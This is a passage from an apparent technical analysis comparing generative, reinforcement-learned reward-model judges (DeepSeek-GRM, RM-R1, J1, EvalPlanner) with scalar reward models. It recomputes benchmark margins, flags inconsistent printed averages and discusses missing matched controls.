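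The loss on PPE Correctness is the most surprising result here, because the benchmark should suit a judge that reasons. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* lists five existing tests as the source of its questions: MMLU Pro, MATH, GPQA, MBPP Plus and IFEval. Four fairly small models answered each of 2,555 prompts, for 32 answers per prompt. Even if each prompt counts as one observation, a score near 60% has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 2,555) ≈ 0.019, or about two points. The 6.9-point gap is well outside that.

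The three models with numeric heads all score higher than the judge on this benchmark. BTRM (66.7) and PairRM (64.8), which rate responses without writing any text, also score higher than CLoud (62.4), the judge (59.8) and LLM-as-a-Judge (58.8), which all write text first. On RMB, however, the three models that write (69.0, 64.8 and 63.4) score higher than the two that don't (58.2 and 57.9).

DeepSeek-GRM is probably weak on PPE Correctness because it writes critiques rather than full solutions. Applying a principle such as "the answer should be mathematically accurate" doesn't establish whether the answer is 42 or 43. The hinted examples may have made this worse by showing Gemma judgments that asserted the right answer without deriving it. DeepSeek acknowledges that performance drops on questions that need a lot of reasoning or outside knowledge, and suggests a rule-based verifier for them.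 A judge trained to solve the problem first, as RM-R1 is, might still do better.

The strength on RMB is harder to interpret. It may come from the best-of-N questions, where the judge can compare all the candidates in one reading, while PairRM sees two at a time and BTRM one. DeepSeek's remark about more detailed principles for longer lists of answers fits this. But the three models that write could also learn from the general instructions, which may well have helped them recognise good replies to everyday requests and refusals of harmful ones. The RMB results can't separate the effect of writing from that of the extra data.

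Generating principles seems to help. When the judge reasons without first setting its own criteria, its plain average falls from 69.9 to 67.5 with greedy decoding, below all three baselines with numeric heads. With eight votes, it falls from 70.6 to 68.0.

### Where the 72.8 comes from

Liu and colleagues' best reported average for DeepSeek-GRM-27B is 72.8, which is 4.2 points above BTRM. This result uses 32 samples and the meta reward model. The averages below, all from their main results, show how the margin builds up.

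| Version of the judge | Average | Gain from this step | Margin over BTRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejective fine-tuning only, greedy | 68.8 | | +0.2 |
| With reinforcement learning, greedy | 69.9 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| 32 votes | 71.0 | +1.1 | +2.4 |
| 32 votes and meta reward model | 72.8 | +1.8 | +4.2 |

Reinforcement learning contributes about a quarter of the final margin (1.1/4.2 ≈ 26%). The largest single step comes from adding a scalar model, the meta reward model, which raises PPE Correctness by 2.8 points, RewardBench and PPE Preference by 1.9 each, and RMB by only 0.6. It helps most on PPE Correctness, where BTRM has its biggest lead over the judge, and least on RMB, where BTRM trails furthest. You'd expect this pattern if scalar models pick up something on questions with checkable answers that the written critiques miss.

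Without RMB, the judge's average is higher than BTRM's and PairRM's only when it uses the meta reward model. With 32 votes alone, it averages (88.5 + 65.3 + 60.4)/3 = 71.4, below BTRM's 72.2 and PairRM's 72.6. Adding the meta reward model raises its average to (90.4 + 67.2 + 63.2)/3 = 73.6. Even then, it trails BTRM on both halves of PPE, by 68.3 − 67.2 = 1.1 points on Preference and 66.7 − 63.2 = 3.5 points on Correctness.

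The 72.8 is a fair score for a complete system, but it is much weaker evidence for written reasoning because the competing models had no equivalent help. Liu and colleagues could have averaged BTRM's scores with those of a second 27B model, or combined them with the judge's votes. Since BTRM and the judge have nearly opposite strengths, combining the two might have beaten either alone.

The greedy results also make reinforcement learning look slightly better than the sampled results do. When the judge samples a single judgment instead of decoding greedily, its average falls by 2.0 points to 67.9, a drop more than twice the size of its greedy lead over PairRM. With the same single-sample setup, the fine-tuned version without reinforcement learning averages 67.8, and CLoud averages 68.5, 0.6 points above the judge.

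A gain of 0.1 is odd, because GRPO rewards sampled judgments and should improve them. The benefit appears when the samples are combined. Voting over eight samples raises the reinforcement-learned judge by 2.7 points, from 67.9 to 70.6, and the fine-tuned version by only about half as much. Perhaps reinforcement learning makes the judge's errors more varied, so that they cancel out, without making them much rarer. In another ablation, where Gemma learns only from the general instructions and never sees the sampled judgments, reinforcement learning raises the average by 2.6 points, from 66.1 to 68.7. This suggests that the model learns much the same thing from both stages, so whichever comes second adds less.

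### The compute behind 32 votes

In a hypothetical example, the prompt is 200 tokens long, each of the two answers is 400, and each judgment is 300. BTRM processes the prompt with each answer, for 2 × (200 + 400) = 1,200 tokens. The judge processes the prompt and both answers once (1,000 tokens) and writes 32 judgments (32 × 300 = 9,600 tokens), for a total of 10,600. The meta reward model then processes the prompt and both answers with each judgment, for 32 × 1,300 = 41,600 tokens.

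The total is 52,200 tokens, about 43 times as many as BTRM uses. All three models have 27 billion parameters, so each does roughly the same amount of arithmetic per token. Reusing the shared part of the text would considerably reduce the meta reward model's computation. But the judge's output takes longer to generate than the token count suggests, because a model must produce each token before starting the next.

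The judge gains 3.1 points from 32 votes, and 2.7 of those points come from the first eight. The last 24 votes quadruple the amount of text it generates and add 0.4 points. Liu and colleagues emphasise the comparison with model size, but DeepSeek's model card recommends the much larger DeepSeek-V3 for production use, citing its scale and more recent training data.

### Are scalar models more biased across domains?

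In response to the PPE Correctness result, Liu and colleagues accept that the models with numeric heads do better on questions with checkable answers. But they argue that these models are biased across domains, doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others, and gain little from repeated sampling.

Their own scores allow a rough test of the first part. Subtracting the average of the five greedy or scalar results on each benchmark (84.0, 66.0, 62.5 and 62.7) shows where each model is unusually strong or weak. Raw scores don't show this, because every model scores higher on RewardBench than on PPE.

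| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Judge | −0.6 | −1.8 | −3.7 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | −2.3 | +2.3 | +4.2 | −4.8 |
| CLoud-Gemma-2-27B | −2.0 | +1.1 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek-PairRM-27B | +3.1 | −0.2 | +2.3 | −4.5 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, greedy | +2.0 | −1.3 | −2.7 | +6.3 |

BTRM and the judge are equally uneven across the benchmarks. BTRM's results range from 4.8 points below average to 4.2 above, and the judge's from 2.7 below to 6.3 above, so both have a spread of 9.0. CLoud, which has a numeric head, has the smallest spread, at about 3. The exact figures would change if the average included different models, but there is little support here for the idea that scalar models are the biased ones. The judge has a different bias, which happens to earn slightly higher scores on the chosen benchmarks.

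The public Skywork model scores about 94 on RewardBench and 57 on PPE, which fits Liu and colleagues' description better. But this unevenness may come from its training data, so the retrained scalar models are the better test.

The evidence supports the second part of the reply. Repeated sampling can't improve BTRM. CLoud can sample different critiques and average the resulting scores, but eight samples improve it by only about 0.3 points, compared with 2.7 for DeepSeek-GRM.

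But repeated sampling only gives the judge an advantage if its starting score is high enough. With one sampled judgment, the judge scores 67.9, 0.7 points behind BTRM's 68.6, so its first few votes only close the gap. On PPE Correctness it never catches up with BTRM's 66.7, since 32 votes raise its score only from 59.8 (greedy) to 60.4. Voting removes random errors, but most of the judge's errors on those questions appear to be consistent. BTRM's 66.7 was hard for a reasoning judge to match in early 2025, and the J1 paper copies it as a baseline, although later public scalar models have surpassed it.

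## RM-R1: public scalar models and an answer-only control

Chen, Li and colleagues presented RM-R1 at the ICLR conference in 2026. They compared their judges with nine public scalar models and, unlike DeepSeek's researchers, trained none of their own. An appendix describes RM-R1 as the first demonstration with a fully open recipe that "generative RMs can outperform scalar RMs on public benchmarks". On the paper's three-benchmark average, both 32B judges and one of the two 14B judges beat every scalar model, but neither 7B judge does. The only matched control is a judge that gives its verdict without reasoning. Although this control isn't a scalar model, comparing against it gives better evidence of what the reasoning is worth than comparing against any of the nine public models.

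### Two routes to a judge

RM-R1 has six versions. Three start from Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. These three first learn to imitate the roughly 8,700 written judgments by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 described earlier. They then go through reinforcement learning on about 64,000 more pairs, with a reward only for correct verdicts. Chen, Li and colleagues also tried rewarding correct formatting, but it made no significant difference, probably because the judges had already learned the format from the written judgments.

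RM-R1 prompts the judge to sort each question into one of two types. If the question needs maths, code, specialist knowledge or several steps of inference, the judge solves it and then checks both answers against its own solution. For chat, which includes safety questions, the judge writes a rubric (a weighted list of criteria), justifies the weights and compares the answers on each criterion.

In one example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A 14B judge trained by reinforcement learning alone weighted relevance at 40% and comprehensiveness and clarity at 30% each. It chose the answer that listed more symptoms, which was wrong according to the label. RM-R1 weighted accuracy at 40%, marked that answer down for including symptoms such as vision loss that "are not typical", and chose the other one. Its verdict was correct, but its reason was weak because vision loss is a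 well-known complication of sickle-cell disease. The reward depends only on the verdict, so training doesn't discourage a bad reason that leads to the right choice.

The other three versions start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, Qwen networks that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. These versions skip the imitation stage before reinforcement learning. Their starting models were already trained on about 92 times as many written examples as that stage uses (800,000 versus 8,700), though R1's examples were about solving problems rather than judging answers.

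### The main table, size by size

The table below pairs each judge with the best scalar model of roughly its size in Chen, Li and colleagues' main results. "Distilled" marks the DeepSeek branch. The averages cover RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB.

| RM-R1 judge | Average | Closest scalar model | Average | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct-7B | 73.9 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3 | −3.4 |
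| Distilled-7B | 69.2 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3 | −8.1 |
| Instruct-14B | 77.8 | InternLM2-20B-Reward | 73.8 | +4.0 |
| Distilled-14B | 79.6 | InternLM2-20B-Reward | 73.8 | +5.8 |
| Instruct-32B | 81.2 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 73.8 | +7.4 |
| Distilled-32B | 81.5 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 73.8 | +7.7 |

Two of the printed averages for scalar models don't match their component scores. The main results list the 8B Skywork model at 77.5, but its three scores give (92.5 + 70.1 + 69.3)/3 = 77.3. The 77.5 would be right if its RewardBench score were 93.1, which *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports for a later version of the model. The match may be a coincidence, because InternLM2-20B's printed average is also off by 0.2 (73.6 instead of 73.8) and has no such explanation.

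Instruct-7B ties with InternLM2's 7B scalar model at 73.9 and trails the 8B Skywork model by 3.4 points, but the 32B judges are well ahead of the scalar models. RM-R1 reports that the relative improvement from its training rises roughly in line with model size, and contrasts this with scalar models, where the 8B Skywork model beats the 27B one. But the trend is based on three model sizes, and the two Skywork models come from different families, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, so the comparison doesn't show how the performance of a scalar model built on Qwen would change between 7B and 32B.

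The best scalar average belongs to INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, at 78.8. Distilled-32B beats it by 81.5 − 78.8 = 2.7 points with less than half the parameters. (Other papers give INF-ORM different scores.) The lead comes entirely from one benchmark:

| Benchmark | Distilled-32B | INF-ORM | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.9 | 95.1 | −4.2 |
| RM-Bench | 83.9 | 70.9 | +13.0 |
| RMB | 69.8 | 70.5 | −0.7 |

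In the full RM-Bench results, Distilled-32B leads by 26.2 points in maths (91.8 against 65.6) and 17.3 in code (74.1 against 56.8), but only 7.9 in chat and 0.6 in safety. Maths and code thus account for about 84% of the total lead across the four domains (43.5 of 52.0 points). By difficulty, the judge is 2.3 points behind on the easy comparisons, 9.3 ahead on the normal ones and 31.9 ahead on the hard ones, where the worse answer has the more polished style. The largest leads are where a judge that works out the answer for itself should have the biggest advantage.

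The starting network also matters a lot. Distilled-7B scores 16.9 points higher than Instruct-7B on RM-Bench maths (83.9 against 67.0), although the two judges are the same size and were trained on the same preference pairs. Instruct-7B even scores lower than the scalar InternLM2-7B, which gets 71.4. DeepSeek built its 7B network on a Qwen model that specialises in maths, which may also explain why Distilled-7B is so weak on everyday requests, scoring 55.1 on RMB. A numeric head on the same network might keep some of its ability in maths, but Chen, Li and colleagues didn't try one.

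### Where "up to 4.9%" comes from

The RM-R1 abstract reports that its models beat larger ones, such as INF-ORM and GPT-4o, by "up to 4.9%". In the main results, no RM-R1 judge beats either model's average score by 4.9 points. Distilled-32B leads INF-ORM by 2.7 points and GPT-4o by 3.8 points (81.5 vs. 77.7).

The abstract's figure is probably a relative improvement over GPT-4o, since 3.8/77.7 ≈ 4.9%. The same calculation for INF-ORM gives 2.7/78.8 ≈ 3.4%. If so, the abstract's figure isn't a margin over a scalar model. But Chen, Li and colleagues don't explain the calculation, and elsewhere they use percentages for differences in points. For instance, their "8.7%" lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro on RM-Bench is 83.9 − 75.2 = 8.7 points.

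The GPT-4o average also seems to combine scores from two releases. The main results list the model as the August 2024 release, but the appendix lists the RMB score of 73.8 under the May 2024 release.

In their conference slides, Chen, Li and colleagues repeat the 4.9% figure but use Llama3.1-405B as the example instead of INF-ORM. They also claim only the best or nearly the best performance among generative reward models. This narrower claim fits a figure derived from GPT-4o better than a claim about all reward models would.

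### Shared preference data

RM-R1's preference pairs come from three sources: a cleaned part of Skywork's 80,000-pair set, 8,000 pairs about code, and a maths set of about 10,000 pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues list 81,973 pairs in the original Skywork set, including 27,785 from a source called Magpie Ultra. Chen, Li and colleagues dropped the Magpie Ultra pairs because a formatting marker revealed which answers were rejected. That leaves 54,188 Skywork pairs, or about 75% of RM-R1's training set (54,188/(54,188 + 18,000)).

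Skywork trained both of its scalar models on the whole set with the Bradley-Terry loss. INF, the developer of INF-ORM, says it trained its model on a later version of the Skywork data, after having GPT-4o rate how much better each chosen answer was than the rejected one. These three models are the closest public match to RM-R1 on data. InternLM2's scalar models were trained on 2.4 million other pairs.

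The two Skywork models are also close in size to RM-R1's 7B and 32B judges, which makes two fairly close comparisons possible. They give opposite results:

| Comparison | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct-7B minus Skywork 8B | −7.3 | +0.1 | −2.9 | −3.4 |
| Instruct-32B minus Skywork 27B | −2.4 | +11.8 | +12.8 | +7.4 |

Written reasoning might help more in a larger model, or Skywork's 27B model might be unusually poor. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since the 8B model was trained on the same pairs and scores 9.1 points higher on RMB (69.3 vs. 60.2).

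The base models differ in both comparisons, and so do some of the data. Skywork's scalar models were trained on the flawed pairs, unlike RM-R1, and without its extra code and maths pairs. Such differences in data can easily change a score by several points. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained the same 8B Llama model on an older collection of 700,000 pairs, it scored 86.9 on RewardBench, compared with 92.5 when trained on their own set of 80,000. They later filtered that set down to 66,000 pairs, which raised the 8B score to 94.9, and adding 20,000 carefully chosen pairs raised it to 95.5. They didn't release these models, partly because they couldn't tell whether the higher scores reflected better judgment or overfitting to the benchmark. Still, a scalar model trained on RM-R1's cleaner data might well have been a stronger baseline than the one in the table.

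The extra maths pairs could help a scalar model too. DeepSeek's retrained scalar model was trained partly on right and wrong maths solutions, and it beat every version of DeepSeek-GRM on PPE Correctness. About half of the Magpie pairs in the public Skywork models' training data are maths, but the labels on those pairs don't come from checking the solutions.

ArmoRM, a scalar reward model, labeled many of the Skywork preference pairs in RM-R1's training set. It scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest and lowest became the chosen and rejected answers. With Magpie Ultra excluded, 31,754 of the remaining Skywork pairs carry ArmoRM's labels, about 44% of the training set. Instruct-32B thus learned much of its judgment from a scalar model that it now beats by 7.0 points (81.2 vs. 74.2). These labels are probably more accurate than ArmoRM's benchmark scores suggest, because telling the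 best of five answers from the worst is much easier than most benchmark questions.

The training data for Skywork's scalar models overlapped with RewardBench's test prompts, but this doesn't seem to have raised their scores. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, RewardBench maintainer natolambert traced the overlap to Magpie Ultra. The matches cover 673 RewardBench prompts, 530 of them about maths or code. After Skywork removed about 5,000 training pairs and retrained its models, their RewardBench scores rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8B model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27B model. RM-R1's main results use the older, lower scores.

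### The answer-only control

Chen, Li and colleagues trained their matched control from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same starting model as Instruct-32B. The control reads the prompt and both answers and learns by supervised fine-tuning to write the verdict immediately. The table shows it alongside several variants, where "distilled" means trained to imitate the judgments of Claude and o3.

| 32B model | Data | Writes reasoning? | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
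|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 9K | No | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| Distilled | 9K | Yes | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| Answer-only | Full | No | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Distilled, then answer-only | Full | No | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| RM-R1 (Instruct-32B) | Full | Yes | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

The averages are the printed ones. The 76.6 in the first row should be 76.8, and the 79.2 should be 79.1.

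With the full data, RM-R1 beats the answer-only control by 0.5 points on RewardBench (91.4 vs. 90.9), 3.7 on RM-Bench (79.1 vs. 75.4) and 7.1 on RMB (73.0 vs. 65.9), and by 3.8 on average (81.2 vs. 77.4). The RewardBench difference is too small to mean much, since a score near 91% on about 3,000 prompts has a 95% margin of error of about one point. The other two differences are probably real. An earlier version of the paper reported 92.9 for RM-R1 on RewardBench in this comparison, which would raise that margin to 2.0 and the average to 4.3.

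The control, a judge that writes only its verdict, helps separate the effect of written reasoning from the rest of the larger margins over public scalar models. Instruct-32B beats Skywork's 27B model by 7.4 points on average, and the answer-only judge beats the same model by 77.4 − 73.8 = 3.6, so about half of the lead does not come from written reasoning. On RM-Bench, Instruct-32B beats INF-ORM by 79.1 − 70.9 = 8.2 points, and the answer-only judge beats INF-ORM by 4.5, more than half of that lead. This is surprising because reasoning should matter most on RM-Bench.

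RMB contributes most to the control's deficit, possibly because answer-only training hurts performance there. More of this training lowers the RMB score slightly, from 66.9 with 9,000 pairs to 65.9 with the full set. The distilled judge scores 72.0 on RMB but drops to 65.4 after further training to give only the verdict. Perhaps the judge learns cues from the Skywork pairs that don't carry over to RMB. Stopping the training earlier might have produced a stronger control.

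A scalar model wouldn't necessarily have the same weakness. Skywork's 8B model learned from many of the same pairs and scores 69.3 on RMB, 3.4 points above the 32B answer-only judge, although its 27B model scores only 60.2. Unlike a scalar model, the answer-only judge reads both answers together, keeps the layer that predicts words, and learns to produce a verdict rather than a score. DeepSeek's retrained models suggest that reading the answers together needn't change the average score much (69.0 for PairRM against 68.6 for BTRM), but it changed scores on individual benchmarks by up to 5.4 points.

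A matched scalar control would have been easy to add. Skywork's recipe is to put a numeric head on an instruction-following model and train it for two passes through the pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tried eight losses and found that the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss worked best, which made it a good default. RM-R1's 3.8-point margin is evidence that a judge trained to reason beats one trained to answer immediately, but it doesn't measure how either would compare with a scalar model built on Qwen2.5-32B.

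### How much comes from the teachers

RM-R1 and the answer-only control learned from the same pairs, but RM-R1 also learned from judgments written by two stronger models. Those judgments contain subject knowledge and reflect the criteria those models prioritized, neither of which the control could get from a label. The control also had no reinforcement learning. The 3.8-point difference therefore combines the effects of writing out reasoning, training on the stronger models' judgments, and reinforcement learning.

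The distilled judge shows that the first two matter even without reinforcement learning. It was trained on only about 9,000 pairs, yet its average of 79.2 is 1.8 points higher than that of the answer-only judge trained on all the data. Reinforcement learning on the other 64,000 pairs adds 2.0 points, bringing the average to 81.2. So nearly half of the final judge's 3.8-point margin over the answer-only control is present before reinforcement learning.

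The judge that learned from the teachers' text and was then trained to answer immediately averages 77.8, only 0.4 points above the ordinary answer-only control. If the text had mainly added knowledge to the network, you'd expect a larger gain, although the later training may have erased some of that knowledge. The text seems to help mostly when the judge can write similar reasoning at test time. The small gain is also weak evidence that a scalar model wouldn't improve much if it were built by putting a numeric head on the distilled judge.

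Separating reasoning from the teachers requires a judge that reasons but never sees their text. Chen, Li and colleagues did train such judges at 32B, but report only their RewardBench scores:

| 32B model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, untrained | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
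| With rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| With rubrics and sorting by type | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| RM-R1, which adds the teachers' text | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

The best judge trained without teachers scores 90.8 on RewardBench, and the answer-only control scores 90.9. So on this benchmark, reinforcement learning with written reasoning does no better than supervised training on the verdict alone unless the judge has also learned from Claude and o3. But RewardBench is the benchmark where even the complete RM-R1 barely beats the control. The no-teacher judge's scores on RM-Bench and RMB would be much better evidence, but the paper doesn't report them.

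Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, though it accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points by which the average improves over the untrained model. They also write that the teachers' text improves performance "across all axes", but the reasoning score falls from 96.3 to 95.2 when they add it. The biggest gain is in ordinary chat, which rises from 92.3 to 95.3. This makes sense if reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve maths problems more easily than it teaches good criteria for a conversation. The no-teacher results may also partly reflect bad luck, since a 14B version became unstable near the end of training.

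The appendix gives a mathematical argument for adding reinforcement learning after imitation. Suppose a shortcut gives the right verdict most of the time but fails on a fraction ε of the imitation examples and on a larger fraction δ of the cases met in reinforcement learning. Replacing the shortcut with a sound method then improves the imitation loss by ε but the expected reward by δ. With ε = 1% and δ = 10%, for instance, the improvement is ten times as large in reinforcement learning. Developers keep only good judgments as imitation examples, and the argument depends on the assumption that shortcuts fail less often on those.

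This may explain why RM-R1 improves on the distilled judge, but it doesn't obviously explain the gap between RM-R1 and the answer-only control, which trains on all the labelled pairs rather than a selection of good written judgments.

Chen, Li and colleagues also tested how the length of the reasoning affects accuracy. They trained the 14B judge from the DeepSeek branch with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens per judgment, using the same data and settings, and tested each version at its own limit. Accuracy rose with the limit. The teachers can't explain that trend, because every version started from the same network. But that network had learned from DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length, so part of the trend may come from lower limits cutting off judgments before the verdict, in which case they get no credit.

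### Strong judges missing from the main table

For brevity, Chen, Li and colleagues include in their main results only the models they call the best-performing in each category. They leave out at least one strong judge that appears in the appendix, SFR-LLaMa-3.1-70B-Judge-r, a generative judge that Salesforce trained on a fixed set of examples without reinforcement learning. It scores 92.7 on RewardBench, 1.3 points above Instruct-32B and 1.8 above Distilled-32B. Liu, Zeng and colleagues list a smaller judge from the same family, SFR-nemo-12B-Judge-r, at 90.3, though they mark the score as unverified. Both of RM-R1's 14B judges score lower (88.2 and 88.9).

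The 70B Salesforce judge may be missing because the appendix has no RM-Bench or RMB results for it, which leaves it without a three-benchmark average. Starling-RM-34B, a scalar model, may be missing for the same reason. Its 71.2 on RMB is the best scalar result on that benchmark, 1.4 points above Distilled-32B but below Instruct-32B's 73.0.

The strongest specialised judge without reinforcement learning in the main results is Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, which SkyworkAI fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (*Introduction to Skywork Critic Series Models*). It scores 2.4 points higher than Distilled-32B on RewardBench (93.3 against 90.9) but 4.6 points lower on average (76.9 against 81.5). The answer-only control also has a higher average than Skywork-Critic, at 77.4, with less than half the parameters and no written reasoning.

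## J1: copied scalar scores and a rival trained on the same data

J1 is Meta's reinforcement-learned judge, built on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Whitehouse and colleagues compared it with three public scalar models on one benchmark, PPE, taking the scalar models' scores from earlier papers. J1-Llama-70B beats the best of the three by 2.1 points, but J1-Llama-8B scores 1.1 points below a scalar model of the same size. The closest match to J1 in the first version of the paper is EvalPlanner, another judge that writes out its reasoning and was trained on the same data. A later version adds an 8B scalar model trained on that data, and whether it beats J1 depends on how the tests treat the order of the answers.

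### Pairs made from altered instructions

J1 is trained on about 22,000 preference pairs, none labelled by people. About 17,000 of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 5,000 from the maths dataset MATH.

For each WildChat prompt, a language model writes a slightly altered version and then a good answer to that version. This answer becomes the rejected answer to the original prompt. In one example, the original puzzle describes an impossible arrangement of three objects and the altered puzzle describes a possible one, so the rejected answer wrongly concludes that the original arrangement is possible. For maths prompts, a model samples several solutions. Those with the correct final answer count as chosen and the others as rejected.

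J1 trains on both orders of every pair in the same batch. It generates five judgments per prompt for GRPO to compare. J1-Llama-8B's headline scores match those of the version trained with the simple reward for a correct verdict, not the version trained with the consistency reward, which requires correct verdicts in both orders.

A pointwise variant reads one answer at a time, writes its reasoning and gives a score from 0 to 10. It needs no labelled scores. The model judges the two answers separately, and both judgments earn the reward if the better answer scores higher, for example if the chosen answer gets 7.5 and the rejected one gets 6. This variant is close to a scalar model in form, and the main difference is that it writes 300 to 400 tokens before giving a score.

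### Three scalar models on one benchmark

The PPE results in the first version of the paper include the scalar models and both untrained Llama models. The overall score is the average of the scores on PPE's two halves.

| Model | Training pairs | Overall | Preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | | 55.5 | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 80K | 55.6 | 56.6 | 54.7 |
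| J1-Llama-8B | 22K | 59.8 | 60.3 | 59.2 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1,000K | 60.9 | 60.6 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, untrained | | 65.8 | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | 237K | 67.5 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 22K | 69.6 | 66.3 | 72.9 |

The scalar scores come from the DeepSeek-GRM paper and the paper that introduced PPE. Copying them is reasonable, because PPE has fixed pairs and a scalar model gives the same scores on every run. The bigger problem is that the comparison stops there. The table for RewardBench, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval has no scalar models at all. (FollowBenchEval has 205 pairs and tests whether a judge can check several constraints at once, such as a word limit and a required word.)

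Whitehouse and colleagues use a narrower set of rivals on the other benchmarks because, they say, EvalPlanner is superior to the other baselines. But EvalPlanner-70B scores 67.9 on PPE, only 0.4 points above BTRM, and trails BTRM by 2.7 points on human preferences. That is a weak reason to drop every scalar model, and INF-ORM was an obvious one to include. Its scores in the RM-R1 paper are higher than J1-Llama-70B's on RewardBench (95.1 against 93.3) but much lower on RM-Bench (70.9 against 82.7).

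Skywork's 27B model is a weak baseline on PPE. It barely beats the 8B Llama before J1 training, and its scores on the maths and science pairs (46.2 and 44.7) are below chance. J1-Llama-8B's 4.2-point lead over it is therefore weak evidence that RL-trained judges beat scalar reward models.

### The margins at each size

At 70B, the only serious scalar rival is DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, the Gemma-based model that DeepSeek trained as a baseline for its own judge. J1's 2.1-point overall lead averages a 2.0-point loss on human preferences and a 6.2-point win on correctness. The parts of the benchmark differ even more:

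| Part of PPE | BTRM-27B | Untrained Llama-70B | J1-Llama-70B | J1 minus BTRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 68.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 | −2.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 68.8 | 72.1 | 79.0 | +10.2 |
| Maths (MATH) | 73.2 | 73.1 | 86.0 | +12.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 56.8 | 61.2 | 65.9 | +9.1 |
| Code (MBPP-Plus) | 68.8 | 59.6 | 66.0 | −2.8 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 66.0 | 62.3 | 67.3 | +1.3 |

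Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scores 65.8 overall before judge training, 1.7 points below BTRM. J1's training raises the overall score by 3.8 points, the correctness score by 7.2 and the human-preference score by 0.4. This fits the training data, from which the judge learns to spot wrong solutions and answers to a different question. The data contain little about which of two acceptable answers people like better, whereas BTRM learned from several sets of ordinary preference pairs. A scalar model built on Llama-3.3-70B might also have gained from the larger network, but the paper doesn't include one.

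Voting with 32 judgments raises J1-Llama-70B to 70.4 overall. Its score on human preferences reaches 67.0, still 1.3 points behind BTRM.

At 8B, ArmoRM beats J1 on both halves of the PPE benchmark. Whitehouse and colleagues fairly call J1-Llama-8B "competitive" with ArmoRM, but their abstract claims that J1 outperforms all other existing 8B models, which their PPE table contradicts. With 32 votes, however, J1-Llama-8B reaches 61.3 and leads ArmoRM by 0.4.

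Getting this close is a good result for J1's data efficiency, since ArmoRM trained on about 45 times as many pairs (1,000K/22K). But ArmoRM is still the better released 8B model on PPE for one judgment per question, and it takes much less compute to run.

### EvalPlanner, trained on the same pairs

*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EvalPlanner and the 22,000 pairs that J1 later reused. EvalPlanner writes a plan for judging answers to a question, applies it to the two answers and gives a verdict. For a request to extract only a restaurant's name and type, for example, the plan includes a check for extra information, and the judge marks down an answer that adds the location and price.

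To make training examples, the model writes five plans per question without seeing the answers. It then carries out each plan eight times, four times with the answers in each order, for 40 judgments per question. Judgments that reach the right verdict become "chosen" examples, and those that reach the wrong one become "rejected" examples.

The model first imitates a correct judgment for each of 5,000 prompts. It then learns from pairs of judgments by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen judgment relative to the rejected one. Write $q$ for the question and its two answers, $t_c$ and $t_r$ for the chosen and rejected judgments, $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $\pi_0$ for a frozen copy from the start of the round. The standard DPO loss is

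$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(t_c \mid q)}{\pi_0(t_c \mid q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(t_r \mid q)}{\pi_0(t_r \mid q)}\right)$$

where β controls how strongly the loss holds the model to the frozen copy. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a change in log-probability in place of each score, applied to written judgments instead of answers.

DPO is offline because the judgments are fixed before each round begins. EvalPlanner runs two rounds, the second on new prompts with fresh judgments from the improved model. J1's GRPO training is online, so it keeps sampling from the current model and can correct errors that appear during training. EvalPlanner's results weakly suggest that fresh samples help. With a Llama-3.1-70B base, one DPO round on all 22,000 pairs scores 92.5 on RewardBench, and two rounds on the same pairs score 93.9.

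J1 and EvalPlanner share their base models and preference pairs, so the margins below mostly reflect the difference in training method. All scores come from J1's main results.

| Benchmark | J1 minus EvalPlanner, 8B | J1 minus EvalPlanner, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| PPE overall | 59.8 − 54.1 = +5.7 | 69.6 − 67.9 = +1.7 |
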